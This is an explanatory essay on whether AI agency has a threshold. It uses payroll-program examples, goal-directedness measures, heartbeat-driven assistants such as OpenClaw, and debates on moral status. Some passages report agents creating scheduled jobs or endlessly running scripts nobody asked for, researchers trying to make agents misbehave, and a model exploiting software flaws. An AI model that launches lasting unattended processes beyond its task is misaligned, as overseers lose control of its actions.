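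But these smooth results can't show that agency itself is graded. The score is a continuous function of the probabilities of a system's choices, so a small change in those probabilities can't make it jump. The score could still jump if a small change to a program, such as one extra line of code, greatly changed what the program chose.

### Three ways to get a threshold from graded quantities

Even when a quantity varies by degrees, the difference between none and some can matter. Without memory of earlier failures, Program 4 couldn't tell a third failure from a first, so it couldn't follow its rule of emailing the employee after three. Two bits of memory are enough to count to three. But going from no memory to some doesn't always make much difference, since Program 2 would pay the same wages even if its ledger were enormous.

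A threshold can also come from combining several conditions, each with its own cut-off. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats its measures as a profile and associates agency with three of them being present together. Ferreira sets a minimum of five elements for agency and also proposes measuring how fully each one operates. A program could improve gradually on all five and become an agent only when the last one reached the required level.

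The importance of a threshold depends on where it comes from. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades several aspects of a system's intentionality, including whether it keeps a stable goal. Organisations can use the levels as thresholds for managing risk. That may be sensible, but these thresholds reflect a decision about how to treat systems, and a system need not change suddenly when it reaches the next level.

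When a task requires several steps to succeed, gradual improvement at each step can make success at the whole task rise steeply. To pay a new employee, Program 6 might have to notice that her bank details are missing, email her, understand her reply, update her record and send the money. If each step works 50% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds 3% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 59% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 95% of the time. A company would see the program go from useless to reliable, although its success rate rose smoothly.

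Finally, a smooth change in one quantity can have an abrupt effect on what eventually happens. Suppose an employee's pay is off by £100, and each month a program corrects a fraction k of the remaining error:

next error = (1 − k) × current error

| k | Error after 1, 2 and 3 months | What eventually happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 100, 100 | The error stays the same |
| 0.5 | 50, 25, 12.5 | The error disappears |
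| 1.9 | −90, 81, −72.9 | The error disappears |
| 2.1 | −110, 121, −133.1 | The error keeps growing |

For any k between 0 and 2, an error of any size shrinks towards zero, and so does any later error if something else disturbs the employee's pay. At exactly 2, the error alternates between £100 and −£100 forever. The program's tendency to correct pay therefore starts as soon as k rises above 0 and stops when k reaches 2, even though k can vary smoothly.

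Someone who watched for only a year might miss the threshold at k = 2, because after twelve months the remaining error is about £89 if k is 1.99 and £113 if it is 2.01. The difference becomes obvious only if the program keeps running. This is a real threshold for goal-directedness, but a simple heating controller can cross it too, so crossing it doesn't make Program 6 special.

### The objection that goals can't be measured objectively

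In August 2025, Rajcic and Søgaard argued in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern special cases. If the mouse's grid contains no cheese, or if the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is trying to get cheese.

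MacDermott and colleagues' score is 0 in both cases if every outcome is worth the same. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when there is no cheese, 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But that seems to be the right result, because nobody can tell whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it move around a grid that has none.

It is harder to say exactly what a system's goal is. A mouse might be after cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or anything that will stop it being hungry. "Pay everyone correctly" and "pay everyone correctly by Friday" predict the same choices from Program 6 in any month when nothing runs late. An observer could tell these two goals apart by delaying the bank's reports until after Friday, but there will always be other goals that fit the results so far equally well.

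Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the method assumes the rest of the world follows fixed probabilities. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The method could have this problem with Program 6 if a bank's fraud team changed its checks in response to the program's retries.

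Looking inside a system may not avoid these difficulties, because two systems can pursue the same goal with quite different machinery. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted data points into classes and didn't pursue anything. Another method might also have succeeded where these classifiers failed.

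Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows how well a modelling framework fits a system, not an underlying property of that system. They don't think the measures are "fundamentally misguided", but they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that these measures make the interpretation explicit, because anyone who uses one has to say which goals they are considering. Two people who choose the same goals and tests should get the same score, so the score is objective in the way that velocity relative to a track is. But the score doesn't tell us which goal to choose, so anyone who found a jump would have to check that it didn't disappear under a slightly different goal.

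### Measures applied to language models

A language model may fail at a task because it isn't able to do it, even if it is using every ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

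For example, researchers asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were often slightly wrong. They worked out what each model could do by testing the parts of a task separately. Suppose a tower of random blocks would be 15 cm high on average, and a model that used its measuring ability fully would reach 17 cm. If the model's towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

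Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025 scored below 1. They took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little. Much better models have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The definition is still useful for finding out whether a model is using all of its ability, but it wouldn't help locate the start of agency, because Program 4 has no unused ability and would presumably score 1.

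Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square, one move at a time. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids, 84.1% on 11-by-11 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the goal and not to familiar layouts. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

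Arghal and colleagues agree with Rajcic and Søgaard that behaviour alone isn't enough, so they also looked at how the model seemed to represent the grid. They trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the language model's internal activity. The maps were rough, but on average 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's failures may have come from an inaccurate representation of where things were rather than a lack of direction towards the goal.

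Some of these matches would happen by chance, since there are only four possible moves. The researchers also couldn't reliably change the model's moves by altering the internal activity they had read the maps from. So it isn't certain that the model uses this information to choose its moves.

The model's performance declined as the grids got harder, but it didn't collapse at any particular size. This is weak evidence about whether agency has a threshold, because the researchers changed the task and not the agent.

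*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) reports something more like a gap between kinds of system. Presgraves rates six systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once for their behaviour during tasks and once for their behaviour while idle. To reach level 4 while idle, a system must stay active with every trigger removed, including messages, schedules and outside events. Only Airi, a companion system, passed this test. It averaged 3.71 during tasks and 3.86 while idle, whereas Claude Code averaged 2.29 and 0.57.

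This is poor evidence for a real gap. Presgraves built Airi and was the only rater. He had used Airi for about eleven months but rated the other systems mainly from documentation. His rules also help create the gap, since no system can score above 3 on any idle dimension without passing the test.

The test depends on what counts as a trigger. Like Ferreira, Presgraves excludes timers that don't determine what the system does, so Program 6's heartbeat might not count, even though the program would do nothing without it.

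### What would count as evidence for a threshold

An experiment that could reveal a threshold would change one feature of a system in small steps while keeping everything else the same. MacDermott and colleagues did this with the share of random moves, but that share directly sets the choices they were scoring, so the score couldn't jump. None of the language model studies did this. A simple version of Program 5 shows what the results might look like if the feature were feedback. Suppose one delay works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time. The program tries each delay equally often but reads only some of the bank's reports, then settles on whichever delay looks better. We can run many copies of the program and score them by how often they settle on the better delay.

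| Share of reports the program reads | Score after 100 tries of each delay | Score after 10,000 tries of each delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 bits | 0.61 bits |
| 10% | 0.09 bits | 1.00 bits |
| All | 0.61 bits | 1.00 bits |

After 100 tries, a program's score rises gradually with the share of reports it reads. After 10,000, most of the improvement comes between reading none and reading a few per cent. With enough tries, even a program that reads one report in a thousand will almost always find the better delay, while a program that reads none will never do better than chance. The more tries the programs get, the more their scores look like there is a threshold between no feedback and some.

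Researchers could run a similar experiment on Program 6 by changing how many of its past results it can read and then testing it with banks it has never dealt with. The best evidence for a threshold would be a rise in measured goal-directedness that became sharper as they took smaller steps and let the program run for longer, and that appeared in roughly the same place when they used other measures or slightly different goals. If the rise instead became more gradual, or moved whenever they redefined the goal, that would favour the graded view.

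Researchers would need to measure goal-directedness on many different tasks, because a program can go from failing a task to passing it by learning a single fact, such as a bank's new account format. A rise in measured goal-directedness would be more convincing if the program also began to recover from problems nobody had prepared it for.

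## What memory, self-scheduling and feedback change in deployed agents

Many programs now in use have a memory file, a timer and tools that report what happened, as Program 6 does. If adding one of these features turned a program into an agent, the program's behaviour ought to change noticeably. But developers usually add all three together, which makes it hard to tell what each one does. It is also easy to think a program is acting on its own initiative when it is running on a timer that someone else set.

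### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that became popular in early 2026. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied it forensically by comparing a computer's disk before and after each of the agent's actions. They describe OpenClaw as a layer of ordinary software around a language model. Its central component, the gateway, is a program that runs all the time, passing messages between the user's chat apps and the model and operating tools when the model calls them.

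A message from the user starts a run, and so does a heartbeat, which by default comes every 30 minutes. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, explain what happens when it does:

1. The gateway's timer fires, and the gateway sends the model a prompt telling it to follow a checklist.
2. The gateway adds the agent's files to the prompt. These hold its operating instructions, its persona, facts about the user, notes on tools and the checklist itself. In private conversations the gateway also adds a file of long-term memories.
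3. The model replies. If nothing needs attention, it gives a set reply that the gateway hides from the user. Otherwise it can use tools, for instance to answer an email, and the gateway returns the results to it.
4. The model can write notes in a daily log or in the long-term memory file, and later runs may read them.

The model stays the same throughout. Apart from chance, its behavior changes only because the gateway gives it different text. The agent can edit both its notes and its operating instructions, so here too it is hard to separate memory from rules.

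By default, heartbeats run in the same conversation as the user's messages but don't appear in the chat window. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that material an agent meets during these background runs can change how it later behaves towards its user.

Gruber and Hilgert point out that the same input can lead to different actions, because the actions depend heavily on the model and on what has happened before. A single run is therefore poor evidence of what a feature does. Researchers would have to run the agent many times both with and without the feature to find out.

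### Timers that designers set and schedules that agents can edit

If OpenClaw checks someone's email at three in the morning, that may be only because its designers chose a 30-minute interval. But the agent can also schedule itself by creating jobs to run later, such as checking a calendar in 20 minutes.

Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, examined the code of twelve open-source projects for building personal assistants and AI companions. One of them, dylan-heartbeat, gives an existing chat companion a timer that wakes the model when the user has been silent for a set time. In another, Letta Code, the agent can schedule its own future runs and write the prompts it will receive. But Letta Code's standing instructions require the agent to schedule a later run for any commitment that extends beyond the current run. An agent that schedules itself because of this instruction is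 following its designers' instructions, much as Program 3 does.

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two arrangements. It is designed for problems with no known best solution, where agents make repeated attempts and receive a score for each. Its heartbeats depend on the attempts rather than the clock. After every attempt, the system prompts the agent to write down what it has learned; after every tenth, to organise the notes; and after five without improvement, to try something fundamentally different. Agents can change these intervals and add prompts of their own, but they can't delete the prompts to write and organise notes.

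An editable schedule adds less when something else already wakes the program often. Suppose Program 6 has promised an employee that it will check at noon on Thursday whether her payment has arrived. It could schedule a run for noon, or it could write the promise in its memory file and act on it at the first hourly heartbeat after noon, at most an hour late. If it relied on the memory file and its only timer went off once a month, it might be weeks late. A program with a memory and a frequent timer can therefore do most of what a self-scheduling program does, which is a reason to doubt that self-scheduling alone marks the start of agency.

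Changes to a schedule are more interesting when they follow from something the agent has learned. If a bank posts its reports at 4:00 p.m. and Program 6 moves its check to 4:05, the timing reflects what the program learned about the bank. The programmers could test this by having the reports arrive at ten and seeing whether the check moves too.

### What agents do when nobody has asked for anything

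Feng and colleagues found that in many of the projects, the code gives the model an occasion to act and the model decides what to do. The occasions and the model's options vary widely between projects.

| Project | What starts a background run | What the run can produce |
|---|---|---|
| dylan-heartbeat | Silence from the user | A message, a diary entry or nothing |
| pulse, a companion | A heartbeat | Exploration, creation, a message or rest |
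| Sentient, an assistant | An idle user | Tidier records about the user |
| Letta Code | A time the agent set earlier | More work on an unfinished task |

Developers' choices explain much of the activity that looks spontaneous. In dylan-heartbeat, the model has to produce a particular marker to stay silent, and the program normally sends any other output to the user's phone. A confused reply would therefore arrive as an unprompted message, just as a thoughtful one would. The prompt for Miru, another companion, suggests that a long absence may mean coldness. If Miru then messages the user to ask whether something is wrong, the idea may have come from the prompt.

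Memory also differs between projects. When pulse's model chooses to rest, the program still saves a short note about the interval and passes it to later heartbeats, so the companion can mention its quiet afternoon. dylan-heartbeat also writes diary entries, but Feng and colleagues found no code that gives them back to the model. If there is none, deleting the diary would not change what the companion does. dylan-heartbeat does reload its record of past conversations, so deleting that record could change the companion's next message.

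Feng and colleagues read the code but didn't run it, so they know what can start a message but not how often pulse's model would choose to rest. They also picked twelve projects that differed from one another, so the sample isn't representative.

They then interviewed ten women who had built or modified companions of their own, nine of whom described theirs as a romantic partner. One had once mentioned to her companion that she regretted not attending a particular school. After a scheduled wake-up, the companion searched the school's website, although she hadn't asked it to. She had set up the timer herself, but said the companion had decided for itself what to do once awake. Ferreira also distinguishes between waking a system and deciding what it does.

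The companion's search for the school seems to have depended on both the timer and the memory. Without the timer, the companion would have done nothing until she wrote to it. It might still have searched for something without the memory, but probably not for that school. One could check this by restoring the companion's files to their state before the search and repeating the wake-up a hundred times, with and without the remark about the school. If the companion looked up the school in 40 runs with the remark and in none without it, that would show that the search depended on the memory. The interview can't establish this because it covers only one run, as the user described it.

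Users felt that their companions were independent even when they knew how the mechanism worked. One said she knew that AI has no consciousness, but that her companion had come to feel more like a conscious being. Such reports are better evidence of how people respond to unprompted activity than of how much agency a companion has.

### Experiments without a task

Some researchers have run agents without a task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 a lasting memory and let them choose what to do. Whenever a model finished, the program immediately called it again with its message and thought history. The prompt told each agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, but the paper presents the results as evidence of spontaneous patterns of behaviour.

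The loop therefore ensured that something would happen, and the prompt made exploration likely. An experiment like this can show what different models choose to explore under the same instructions, but not that any of them would have started exploring without them. A better test would offer the model an easy way to stop, and would compare several prompts, including one that didn't mention exploration.

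*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began when the system detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Nobody gave the agent a task. It chose what to do from a set of routines for inspecting and improving the system, but its developers had written those routines and the trigger. A preset policy also ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) makes the stronger claim that an agent used for a specific task is still only a tool, and that a "qualitative shift" occurs when people treat agents as entities that set their own tasks, continue to exist afterwards and leave lasting traces. The paper's agent takes prompts and feedback from a user but sets its own task. It can also read and write files, so it can keep notes and continue a project from one run to the next.

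Being able to continue a project is a real change, but a person could give the model much the same ability by pasting yesterday's notes into today's prompt. The agent does choose its task, but only because its designers made that a step in the loop. It would be more surprising if an agent whose instructions didn't mention choosing tasks began choosing them.

### Agents that waited for instructions

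Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents many opportunities of this kind. An agent trying to set up an email account, for example, could have listed the steps in its heartbeat checklist and worked through them at half-hour intervals. Each agent had its own virtual machine, access to email and the chat service Discord, and permission to edit any file in its workspace. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks in February 2026.

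The agents very rarely or never acted on their own unless their operators told them to. They usually asked for detailed instructions instead, and one agent, Ash, did so even after being told to act autonomously. Shapira and colleagues found that getting the agents to act on their own resembled ordinary programming more than one might expect, except that the instructions were in natural language.

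Technical faults weaken this finding. Scheduled tasks, which could have reminded the agents to continue their work, often failed to run. Some agents had no working scheduled jobs for the first few days, and the agents' memory was unreliable from one session to the next. The team installed a newer version of OpenClaw on 10 February, which fixed some of these problems, and still didn't see the agents organise their own work without explicit instructions. But it had less than the full two weeks to observe them on the newer version.

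The researchers were also looking for security failures, and didn't try to estimate how often anything happened. Many of them were trying to make the agents misbehave, which isn't the best way to see whether an agent will plan its own work without being asked. Training could also explain the result. Developers train these models to be helpful and respond to requests, so a model might ask for instructions even if it could manage without them. The study is evidence that a timer and a memory file don't by themselves produce much initiative in these two models. It doesn't show that other models would behave the same way, and more capable ones have since come out.

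Presgraves likewise concludes that today's task agents are highly autonomous during a task and almost entirely inactive between tasks. That may only mean most have nothing to activate them between tasks.

Small requests, on the other hand, sometimes led to a lot of activity. A researcher asked Ash to record the time of its last check in a file and watch for the file going out of date. Ash wrote one script to update the file and another to monitor it, then reported that the setup was complete. Both scripts would run forever without the language model, so one short decision could lead to hours of unattended activity by programs simpler than Program 4.

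In another test, a researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days, during which they designed a protocol for coordinating their work and Flux created a scheduled job that would keep checking for new messages indefinitely. Nobody had asked for the protocol or the job, so this is closer to what one would expect of an agent with initiative. Still, the instruction to keep replying gave each agent a steady supply of prompts. The exchange was also small, at about 60,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or fewer than 7,000 a day.

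An earlier exchange between agents had also seemed endless, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more.

### What happens without the notes

Qu and colleagues measured the effect of stopping agents in CORAL from writing notes and saving "skills", which are reusable procedures and scripts. One test problem was to pack polyominoes, irregular shapes made of squares, into a grid. Another was to make a routine run in as few processor cycles as possible, starting from a version that took 147,734. The results below come from Claude Opus 4.6.

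| Version | Share of the grid covered | Processor cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.0% | – |
| One agent, repeated attempts, no notes or skills | 77.3% | 1,601 |
| One agent, repeated attempts, with notes and skills | 80.2% | 1,350 |
| Four agents sharing notes and skills | 84.2% | 1,103 |

Without notes and skills, the agent's best routine took 18.6% more cycles, and its results were 3.6% worse on the packing problem and 2.7% worse on a scheduling problem. The routine was still about 92 times as fast as the original, compared with 109 times with notes and skills. The notes and skills seem to have made a difference of degree, since they helped on all three problems but the agent was already good without them.

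Making repeated attempts and seeing the scores seems to have mattered more than keeping notes. On the packing problem, an agent without notes covered 21 percentage points more of the grid than a single attempt did, and notes added only three more. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because an agent that makes many attempts also uses far more computing time. Qu and colleagues disabled notes and skills, but CORAL also keeps a record of every attempt and its score, so the agent without notes still had some memory.

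The value of notes depended on the problem. On the easier problems, 24% of all attempts improved on the agent's best result so far, compared with 26% of attempts in which the agent had read its notes. On the routine, the figures were 43% and 55%. Agents often just logged their progress on the easier problems, while on the harder ones they recorded what was slowing the program down or which approaches had failed. These percentages are weaker evidence than the removal test. They don't prove that reading the notes caused the improvements, since an agent might consult them when it already has a promising idea.

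Qu and colleagues didn't remove the heartbeats separately, so it isn't clear how much these prompts to reflect added. Some of the loss in the removal test might even be due to them, because they tell the agent to write notes and have much less effect when it can't.

In a test of sharing, four agents that could read one another's notes and attempts did better on all three problems than the best of four agents working alone. The gain therefore came from more than having four tries.

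CORAL and an older system, OpenEvolve, differ in how much of the search the language model controls. Both keep past solutions and score new ones, so a checklist of features such as memory and feedback would hardly distinguish them. But in OpenEvolve a fixed procedure selects the solutions the model sees, while in CORAL the agent decides what to look at, when to run its own tests and when to submit an attempt. With the same model, OpenEvolve reached 2,740 cycles after 363 attempts, and a single CORAL agent reached 1,350 after 56. This large difference suggests that the model's degree of control matters a lot, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

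### How long agents run without a person

Usage data may be a simpler way to see how independent agents have become. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works without human intervention. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this stayed fairly stable. The longest turns got longer, however. In October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026, one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes.

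A much larger figure circulating at the time was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that a model could handle tasks of almost five hours. Anthropic, quoted in the AI newsletter Latent Space, explained that this is the time a person would need for the task, not the time the model runs. METR also tests models without human interaction, whereas in practice Claude Code stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

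These figures are almost a year old, and newer models can do longer tasks, but more recent figures would have the same limitation as evidence about agency. A turn in Claude Code normally begins when a user asks for something, so even a turn of several hours may be a long response to one request. A turn's length also depends on the model's speed, since a faster model could finish the same work in half the time without being less independent. Program 3 could run unattended for years and only pay the same people by the same rule.

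### Which features complete a loop

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents for molecular research, suggests a better way to judge memory and planning than checking whether a system has them. It holds that they should count towards a system's autonomy only if they help it complete a broader feedback loop. Memory might help one system recover from a failed calculation and help another collect evidence from several projects and decide what to study next. It contributes to much more in the second case.

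The review also proposes measuring how often a system has to involve a person:

R = N_gate / N_decision

R is the number of points at which a human must step in (N_gate) divided by the number of consequential decisions in a piece of work (N_decision). If Program 6 makes 200 such decisions in a month and the company requires approval for ten of them, R is 0.05. R is more informative than running time, but it partly measures the company's rules. A manager could lower it to zero by cancelling the approvals, without changing the program. The formula also gives a decision about £10 the same weight as one about £10,000.

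Studies of single features can be misleading, partly because some behavior depends on a completed loop of several features. Program 4, for example, can respond to a bounced payment only if it has memory, a timer and feedback.

| Missing feature | What happens when a payment bounces |
|---|---|
| Memory | The program can't count to three failures, so it never emails the employee |
| Timer | The program does nothing until the clerk next starts it |
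| Feedback | The program never finds out that the payment bounced |

Adding only a timer or only a ledger to Program 1 would change almost nothing, but adding the one missing feature to a program that already had the other two would change a lot. Outcome feedback seems to make the difference in the payroll series because it was added last, after the ledger and the timer. If the programmers had started with the bank's reports and the ledger and added the timer last, the same jump would have appeared when the program began to start itself.

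## What moral status and legal rules need from the answer

Suppose the company wants to replace Program 6 and delete its memory file. Most people would say it can do this as freely as it can scrap a printer, but some philosophers think a sufficiently capable agent would have a claim to better treatment. Whether the company owes the program anything, and whether a law applies to it, seem to be yes-or-no questions. One might infer that agency must have a threshold, because otherwise it couldn't settle them.

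### How agency might matter morally

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Torturing a bear for fun is wrong because of what it does to the bear, whereas smashing a car is wrong because of the effect on its owner. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use the bear to separate moral status from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons. A bear lacks that capacity, so it deserves no blame for stealing food from campers.

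Most philosophers who write about the subject base moral status on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Several have recently suggested that some form of agency could be enough, even without consciousness. Dung doesn't commit to this view, but he asks which of his five dimensions of agency could support it.

Minimal goal-directedness seems necessary for moral status, since a system that prefers nothing has no interests to respect, but Dung doesn't think it is sufficient. Program 4 seeks, in his undemanding sense, to get payments through, but it doesn't follow that a bounced payment matters to the program. Planning gives a system long-term goals, and death is arguably bad partly because it frustrates such goals. But if a system's interests don't matter morally, making them longer-term doesn't change that.

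Dung finds reflection more promising. A system that can examine its interests and endorse or reject them cares about those interests, and this care might be what makes them matter morally.

Very simple reflection wouldn't be enough to make something a person. Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other beings in having desires about which of their own desires should move them. In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, Arneson (1999) imagines two kinds of deer that are alike except that one kind, when in heat, briefly wants to be rid of its ordinary desire to graze. No reasoning leads to this wish, and nothing follows from it. It would be absurd to call these deer persons but not the others.

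Programmers could produce something similar by adding the question "Do you endorse your goal?" to Program 6's hourly prompt. The model would probably write "yes". If that answer affected nothing else, it would be no better a basis for moral status than the deer's wish. Reflection would have to affect the program, for instance by leading it to give up a goal after finding reasons against it, and that effect can be larger or smaller.

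### The case for robust agency

In their report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues make a prominent case that agency might be enough for moral status. They set simple agents aside and describe three levels of "robust" agency, each of which they think might be enough. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject those states, and a rational agent can also assess whether they are justified. They admit that agency is a more controversial basis for moral status than consciousness.

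They conclude that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, robustly agentic or both, and that companies should therefore start assessing their systems and preparing policies. This argument doesn't require agency to have a threshold. If there is a 1% chance that the company owes Program 6 something, it might still be worth keeping a copy of the memory file, because storage costs almost nothing. A 2% chance would make the case for keeping it slightly stronger.

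Other theories also allow for moral status without consciousness. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) mentions desire-satisfaction theories, on which things go well for a being when it gets what it wants, and perfectionist theories, on which a being might matter because it can develop its capacities.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that software could in principle be a person, which is a stronger claim than that it could have moral status. In John Rawls's political philosophy, a person is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what is worth pursuing in life that she can revise and act on. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so a program that felt nothing could still be a person with claims of its own. They don't think today's agents have these capacities, and they expect developers would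 have to build them in deliberately.

On this account, memory matters for personhood in a way it doesn't for sentience. A language model that ran for only a few minutes could perhaps have experiences, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that anything could be a person so briefly. A person needs lasting commitments and stable dispositions, and a language model would need software that supplies a memory to have them. Program 6's notes could hold a commitment, such as a promise to an employee. Program 2 also keeps information, but its list of past payments doesn't commit it to anything.

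### Whether anything can matter to a system that feels nothing

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) assumes that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for moral status. If so, Program 6 could make and carry out plans for years, and the company would owe it nothing unless the program was also sentient. Someone who holds this view can still think that a machine could have moral status. In a 2020 survey that *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* cites, about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, and 22% rejected or leaned against it.

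A forum post, *Short response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, explains why agency alone might not be enough for moral status. A being normally has welfare only if things can go better or worse for it. If a system experiences nothing when its goals fail, it is hard to see how the failure is bad for it.

A defender of agency could reply that people can be badly off without feeling it. Someone whose friends secretly despise her lacks the friendship she wants, even if she never finds out. But her desires may matter because she is conscious. Her case shows that a harm can go unfelt, but it doesn't show that a being with no feelings can be harmed. When Program 6 fails to pay an employee, the employee is worse off and the program has not reached its goal, but it isn't obvious that anything else has gone wrong.

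Formosa and colleagues think moral status requires consciousness but not necessarily pleasure or pain. A "philosophical Vulcan", a being whose experiences are never pleasant or unpleasant, could still be aware that something had frustrated its interests. Because they tie moral status to consciousness, they suggest that a program might one day be a moral agent in a limited sense without having moral status. It could weigh ethical principles in many unfamiliar situations and act on its conclusions, but nobody would have duties towards it. They admit that the link between consciousness and moral status needs more defence than they give it.

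Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that focusing on suffering overlooks what persons are owed, since treating a human being merely as something that can feel pain would wrong her. They also think citizens shouldn't base political rights on a dispute about consciousness that may never end. This second objection may be a good reason to keep contested theories of mind out of a constitution, but it doesn't show that a program without experiences has anything at stake.

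### Whether present systems have even basic agency

Formosa and colleagues also deny that current AI systems are agents, even in the basic sense in which a bacterium is one. They say an agent must respond to its surroundings, act without constant direction and change its behaviour through experience. They think systems such as ChatGPT fall short because these systems only react to prompts, can't learn from what happens during use, and pursue goals people set in advance.

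The first two reasons are weaker when applied to the agents of 2026. An OpenClaw agent can run without a message from its user, and it keeps notes, so experience can change what it does even though the language model stays the same. Formosa and colleagues' argument about independence is stronger, since the OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues studied rarely started anything without instructions.

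The complaint about preset objectives could mean that people fixed the goal or that they fixed the way of reaching it. Program 4's programmers fixed both. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe a case where people fixed only the goal. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser and worked out how to exploit them. After an initial request to look for a flaw, it almost always did this without human guidance. If a goal set from outside is enough on its own to rule out agency, the reason must be something like the self-maintenance view's claim that only a system that keeps itself going can have a goal of its own.

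Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed the systems' values and the systems can't critically revise them. This is a reason to doubt that the systems are fully autonomous, but people who grew up that way are still agents and still matter morally. Formosa and colleagues' reason for denying that AI systems have moral status is the absence of consciousness, not this comparison, so that conclusion would stand even if they were wrong about agency.

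### Equal status from unequal capacities

Even if some kind of agency does give a being moral status, this wouldn't show that agency has a threshold. Rawls faced a similar problem about people. He thought everyone with the two capacities of a person was entitled to equal justice, although some people have a keener sense of justice than others. His solution was what he called a range property, which he illustrated with the points inside a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1 and its centre is at (0, 0), a point (x, y) is inside when

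x² + y² < 1.

Being inside a circle is a range property, which means that everything within the range has it equally. In a circle of radius 1, a point 0.99 from the centre is as much inside as a point 0.1 from it, even though their distances differ. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, reports wide agreement that range properties are among the most promising ways to explain how people with unequal capacities can be moral equals.

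Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, distinguishes range properties from bare properties. Being longer than ten metres is a range property, because someone has to choose the threshold. Having any length is a bare property, because it requires no such choice. "Having enough agency" is therefore a range property, and "having some agency" is a bare one.

Arneson objects that Rawls gives no good reason for putting the cut-off in one place rather than another, or for ignoring differences above it. He raises a similar worry about Kantian views, which give equal status to everyone capable of rational agency. He compares them to a view on which tall is better than short, but everyone over six feet has the same first-class status. If height matters so much, it is puzzling that someone seven feet tall doesn't rank above someone barely over six feet.

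Arneson considers replacing the sharp line with a grey area, in which beings have no definite status. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that this only moves the problem to the edges of the grey area. Even if we agree that people under 16 are too young to vote, that people over 21 are old enough, and that the ages between are doubtful, we still have to explain why the doubt begins at 16. The chemistry of water explains why it freezes at 0°C, and the rules of an exam explain why someone passes, but the paper finds neither kind of explanation for moral status. It concludes that any jump in status at a threshold should be moderate, and that large differences in status should depend on how far beings are from the threshold.

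A defender of Rawls can answer part of the objection by explaining the cut-off's purpose. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote his requirement that citizens have the two capacities to the minimum degree they need "to be fully cooperating members of society". Similarly, anyone who can understand and keep an agreement can be a party to one, and being unusually reliable doesn't make someone more of a party. This gives a reason to ignore differences above the cut-off. But where the cut-off falls then depends on what cooperation requires. If social life became more complicated, the cut-off would rise even if nobody's capacities changed.

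### If moral status followed degree

The simplest way to avoid a cut-off is to let a program's status rise with its agency. The table compares this view with three others. It uses Dung's account of the payroll programs, in which Program 4 is the first to have any agency.

| View of moral status | Programs 1 to 3 | Program 4 | Program 5 | Program 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any agency gives full status | None | Full | Full | Full |
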